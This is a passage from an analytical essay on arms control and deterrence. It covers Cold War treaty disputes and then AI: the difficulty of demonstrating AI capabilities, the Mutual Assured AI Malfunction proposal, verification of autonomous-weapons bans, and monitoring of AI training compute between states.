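| How the United States responded | Kept complying, spent more on defences | Kept complying, argued for a looser reading | Complied for five years, then left openly | Kept its moratorium, then ordered tests |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that the United States secretly cheated in response. This counts against the idea that suspicion naturally leads to hidden breaches, but the United States is only one country, and its leaders have to explain their budgets to Congress and expect leaks. The Soviet Union could hide a breach more easily, and it is the only government here that told its own people the other side's cheating justified its own.

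The disputes also do not show that doubt restrained any government that wanted to break out of a treaty. The Americans held back on germ weapons and nuclear tests because they thought they could do without them. They kept observing the missile treaty partly for the sake of their allies. In three of the disputes, the accusing government had other reasons for what it eventually did, so its suspicion may have been a pretext.

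It would be strong evidence that suspicion restrains weapons programmes if a record showed someone arguing against a new weapon because the rival probably had it already. For the germ programme, the most useful papers would be the intelligence reports that reached the Politburo between 1969 and 1972 and the minutes of meetings where they were discussed. If leaders doubted the value of germ weapons until the false American reports arrived, the deception did serious harm. If they had already chosen the programme and used the reports to defend it, the deception probably made little difference. The ministry that holds most of those papers also runs the military germ laboratories that Russia still keeps closed to outsiders.

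For the nuclear tests, researchers need the American assessments of the June 2020 event written before the president gave his order, to check whether analysts already thought it was a Chinese test or whether officials revived an old and uncertain signal after October 2025. More recordings from seismic stations near Lop Nur would help settle what the event was, which is a separate question from why the United States decided to test.

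## Secret AI capabilities and suspected breaches of limits on AI

Outsiders can often detect nuclear and missile tests, but advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to see. A company can make a model much better at finding targets or breaking into computer networks without causing anything a satellite or seismometer would pick up.

### Why AI is hard to show

This makes AI difficult to use as a deterrent. An army can parade its drones, but a drone with excellent software looks the same as one with bad software. Suppose nine in ten states without good software could stage a convincing parade. A rival that put the chance of good software at 4% should raise it only to about 4.4% after seeing one. In the earlier example, a parade that was harder to fake raised the estimate from 4% to 17%.

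A field demonstration is better evidence, but it shows only how well one version performed on one day. The developer may replace the software a month later, and the new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that commanders can trust an autonomous weapon only in conditions covered by its data and tests, and that real combat often falls outside those conditions.

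He imagines a navy that enforces a blockade with unmanned weapons programmed to fire on anything that comes too close. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching enemy knows it, the enemy has a clear line not to cross. If they are reliable but the enemy doesn't know it, the enemy may sail in, which is how the doomsday machine failed in *Dr. Strangelove*. Unreliable weapons can still work as a bluff if the enemy believes they are reliable. The worst case is that the weapons are unreliable and the enemy has no idea what they will do, because then neither side can predict what happens next. A navy that hasn't tested its weapons well may not know which of these situations it is in.

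Sacks considers whether unpredictability alone might deter, since an attacker could fear an ability it can't assess. He thinks unveiling a new autonomous weapon at a large exercise would be a stronger deterrent, partly because Chinese planners would infer that the United States was hiding something even better. Lewis hoped for much the same effect on Soviet planners.

An exercise is less suitable for demonstrating clandestine capabilities such as hacking. A state that proves its AI can break into a rival's air defence network also reveals that such a break-in is possible, and AI makes that hint more valuable. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while having AI agents generate and test a thousand ideas would cost a few hundred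 dollars. At that price, a rival that knows there is something to find has a good chance of finding it. The three, who work with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, expect other countries to keep any such breakthrough secret.

Foreign governments can use and test the models that companies sell, but not the ones that companies keep to themselves, which are often the strongest.

### A discovery announced without its method

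On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

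The warning confused people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the next day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, and they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

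The companies and the government wanted people to change their encryption, which would make the discoveries useless as a weapon. Nobody meant the announcements as a threat. A foreign intelligence service could still learn from them that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that American officials knew about them before the public did. It could not tell whether anyone had used the weaknesses to read its own messages. Its sensible response is to replace the encryption, and the announcements give it no reason to hold back from anything else.

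Codebreaking is also unusual among military uses of AI because a state can prove its ability convincingly while revealing very little about its method. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. A state with a secret way of doing this could publish the factors of a number that nobody else can split. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying, and a state without the method could not fake it, so rivals would have to believe the claim.

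### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers relies on stopping a rival's project and doesn't require any state to demonstrate its own AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that one state could build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone else does. If that state kept control of its AI, it might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

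Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They might then secretly sabotage the training of the AI, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, or bomb them. In the extreme case, they could threaten other things the state values. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, and that states only have to recognise it.

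This is mostly deterrence by denial, because the state expects its project to fail. Suppose a state thinks a monopoly on superintelligence would be worth 100 and the project would cost 20. It also thinks its rivals have a 95% chance of noticing the project, a 95% chance of being willing to sabotage it, and a 95% chance of succeeding if they try. The chance that they stop it is then about 86%. The expected benefit is about 14, which is less than the cost, so the state doesn't start. If the chance that rivals notice falls to 60%, the chance that they stop the project falls to about 54%. The expected benefit rises to about 46, and the state goes ahead.

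MAIM therefore works only if rivals can see the project and the state running it knows they can. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to detect projects mainly through espionage and by satellite, since the data centres are large enough to see easily from space. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. An AI system might inspect a facility on site and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models.

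Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying data centres to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and make cooling very difficult. They add that rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten other targets. But they admit that rumours of such a project could frighten rivals, so they suggest an understanding that nobody will try it, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

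The threat of sabotage is harder to make known. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge", partly so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. But a state that proved it could break into a rival's data centre would help the rival to keep intruders out. If the sabotage stays secret, the owner of the failed training run may blame faulty equipment, and the sabotage then stops one project without deterring the next. Bombing would be a more visible threat, but the other side may doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear-armed state over a computer programme.

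MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction in what triggers the response. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but under MAIM it strikes first because of what it thinks a rival's AI might be able to do later. This makes MAIM a threat of preventive attack. Generous and his co-authors point out that nobody knows where states draw their red lines on AI. The target also needs some assurance that it will avoid sabotage if it keeps its AI programme modest, because otherwise it has no reason to hold back.

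Mistaken attacks are more likely when sabotage does little harm to the attacker. In the Debs and Monteiro example, an attack that lost the attacker 12 and prevented a loss of 60 was worthwhile at a 20% suspicion. If covert sabotage loses the attacker only 2, it is worthwhile at a suspicion of about 3%, and about 97% of the projects damaged at that level would be harmless. Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections partly to spare ordinary AI services. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that any attack would kill fewer people.

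Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it far from clear that superintelligence would give the leading state a monopoly on power. That state would have to be so well protected that no rival could retaliate with unacceptable damage, and several analysts they cite doubt that this is technically possible. But they add that rivals may fear such a monopoly whether or not it is possible. They also say that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

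### Banning a decision

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes MAIM as a form of arms control, though it requires no treaty. A treaty that limits AI has to deal with secret breaches. The most advanced negotiations on such a treaty are about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

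In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann examine how states could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. They find that a ban on all unmanned armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because most of them have no room for a crew. But governments that want to keep remotely controlled drones would ban only those that decide for themselves when to fire. A drone that already finds and tracks targets might need only a software change to fire on its own. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expect states to find such an inspection far too intrusive. But they think a state would struggle to hide the large-scale testing that a powerful autonomous weapon needs.

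Even after an attack, it can be hard to establish what AI software did. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues blame a targeting system that had processed old data listing the school as a military site. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

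Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check individual attacks. Each time an operator ordered a drone to fire, the control station would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device of publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", would store the time and a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes if any part of the record is altered. Another glass box on the drone would log when the weapon fired.

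A treaty organisation would collect the codes during inspections, and they would reveal nothing about the fighting. If someone accused the state of an illegal autonomous attack, it could hand over its record of that attack, and the organisation could use the code to check that nobody had altered the record. This avoids much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors learn about a battle only when the state chooses to release a record to answer an accusation. But the record can show only that a person ordered a particular attack, not that the weapon has no autonomous mode.

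A ban could therefore leave every party assuming that the others have an autonomous option ready. In the earlier example, a party began to cheat once it put the chance that its rival was cheating above about 17%. That threshold assumed the party would lose 4 by secretly arming against an honest rival. If it only has to prepare some software, the loss might be 1, and the threshold would fall to about 5%.

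This shared suspicion might deter a little. An attacker that plans to defeat a fleet of drones by jamming their radio links will be less confident of success if the drones may be able to fight without those links. But the attacker can already see the drones, so the suspected software adds much less to its expected losses than a suspected nuclear bomb would. Suspicion could also make a crisis more dangerous, because commanders who expect the enemy's weapons to react within seconds have a reason to fire first.

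On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva, gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft international rules on autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia prevented negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding treaty or are open to one.

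If the experts produce a treaty, it may have no inspectors. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues fear that an agreement on military AI will end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. They suggest that willing states negotiate separately and allow majority voting, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never signed that ban.

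### Watching the training

Training is easier to watch than software, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing before it started. Laboratories and data centre operators would keep records that are hard to tamper with, and a joint office would compare these with lists of chips. The deal would give each side warning of the other's large training runs but would not limit how powerful the AI could be. Daley thinks this could appeal to both sides if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A side that does expect that has little reason to sign.

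One of Daley's three warnings from the history of arms control is that information proving compliance is hard to separate from secrets, a point made by Coe and Vaynman. A data centre may run commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips, so monitors who check AI training there could also learn how much computing power the country can mobilise and where the bottlenecks are.

He also warns that better monitoring can improve spying. AI that can detect a forbidden training run in the records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, and future AI may extract more from the same stored data. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's argument, a deal became impossible once inspections revealed more valuable information. The deal would still be possible only if better analysis also raised what the monitoring state can detect on its own from 15% to at least 20%.

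The third warning is that science alone can't settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a calculation. The treaty they eventually agreed on didn't cover underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

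These problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying gives monitors less information, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley recommends designing monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected and kept, and having the two sides test the methods together before they negotiate. He admits that this would only slow the cycle. He also warns that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the model is finished and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The other side would then have few good options, which is the problem Iklé raised when he asked what happens after detection.

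Some monitoring could happen inside the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe AI chips with an added processor that can prove to outsiders how the chips have been used. Every country would have to trust the design, so they suggest developing it jointly or having two rival blocs each build a processor that checks the other's. They also suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices. If one device in a thousand were tested and 1,000 were faulty, the chance of catching at least one faulty device would be about 63%. Intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations, so some governments would probably know more than others and might be unable to share their proof.

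This monitoring measures computing, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors have nothing for AI like the sensor that identified banned missiles under the INF Treaty. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer a question, without a new training run.

### Reassuring a rival

Rivals could not learn what a state intends to do with powerful AI even from perfect monitoring. To reduce the risk of a preventive attack on the United States, Patell and Guest ask how it could persuade rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. Schelling thought every deterrent threat needs this kind of assurance.

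Patell and Guest see two obstacles to credible American promises. A promise that binds the United States today might mean little if AI made the country far more powerful, because the penalty for breaking it could be small compared with the gains. American intentions may also change, since new officials will replace the present ones and great power may change the people who hold it. Public promises help only if breaking them would bring a severe penalty, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They therefore also look for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. These range from diplomacy and rules on how the government uses AI internally to writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave.

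They think restraint becomes easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. For example, suppose a rival puts the chance that AI could give the United States overwhelming power at 50%, the chance that it is on track to get there at 50%, and the chance that it would abuse that power at 60%. The combined risk is 15%. If the rival rates the harm from that abuse at 100 and the harm from a preventive attack at 12, it attacks at any risk above 12%. To prevent the attack, the United States only has to persuade the rival to lower its last estimate from 60% to 45%, which brings the combined risk down to about 11%.

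### Would a suspected AI project deter?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model a state may train, so a suspected project breaks no rule. If states do agree on such a limit, the effect of a suspected breach will depend on what other states suspect, as it does with nuclear weapons.

A finished AI model is a computer file, so its owner can keep copies in several places and a rival has no single target to destroy. In this respect it is like a finished bomb in an unknown basement, but it meets the other conditions less well. In the earlier example, a suspected bomb brought an expected loss of 16, which outweighed a gain of 10. If a rival instead suspects, with the same probabilities, a secret AI that could cripple its power grid, and the damage would be 60 rather than 200, the expected loss is only 4.8. That is less than the gain, so the suspicion doesn't deter. The rival may also doubt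 that an AI nobody has used in war would work.

A training project is more like Syria's reactor. It sits in one place, uses a lot of power and can't hurt anyone until it is finished. If the rival sees a 20% chance that it will eventually lose 120 because of the project, stopping the project is worth 24 to it. With covert sabotage, it would lose 2, plus the 4.8 that it might lose if the state already has a secret model and uses it, which is much less than 24. So a suspected project mainly gives the rival a reason to take preventive action.

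That action would more likely be sabotage than bombing if the two states are the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and an open attack on either one's data centres would risk war. Their known arsenals would probably protect the data centres better than suspicion about what the centres contained, much as the artillery near Seoul protected North Korea.

Some suspected AI abilities could be dangerous even if there is no AI project for a rival to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention AI that could locate submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A country that suspected a rival of having such AI would worry that its own submarines could no longer retaliate after an attack. It might then build more weapons, or use its existing ones earlier in a crisis.

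Most of this reasoning rests on guesses about what governments believe, and little evidence is public. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may treat every unreleased model at an American company as a secret government capability. We would need Chinese and American intelligence assessments to know whether either government expects AI to bring a lasting monopoly, how much each can see of the other's AI training, and what each government's leaders have heard about the other's training.

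Engineers could supply other evidence, without access to archives, by testing a monitoring system for data centres. Nobody knows how often such a system would miss a large training run or raise a false alarm, and Daley calls it conjecture that one could keep secrets from a hostile government. Two countries that distrust each other could test a system on a few of their own data centres and let each side try to learn more from the records than the agreement permits.
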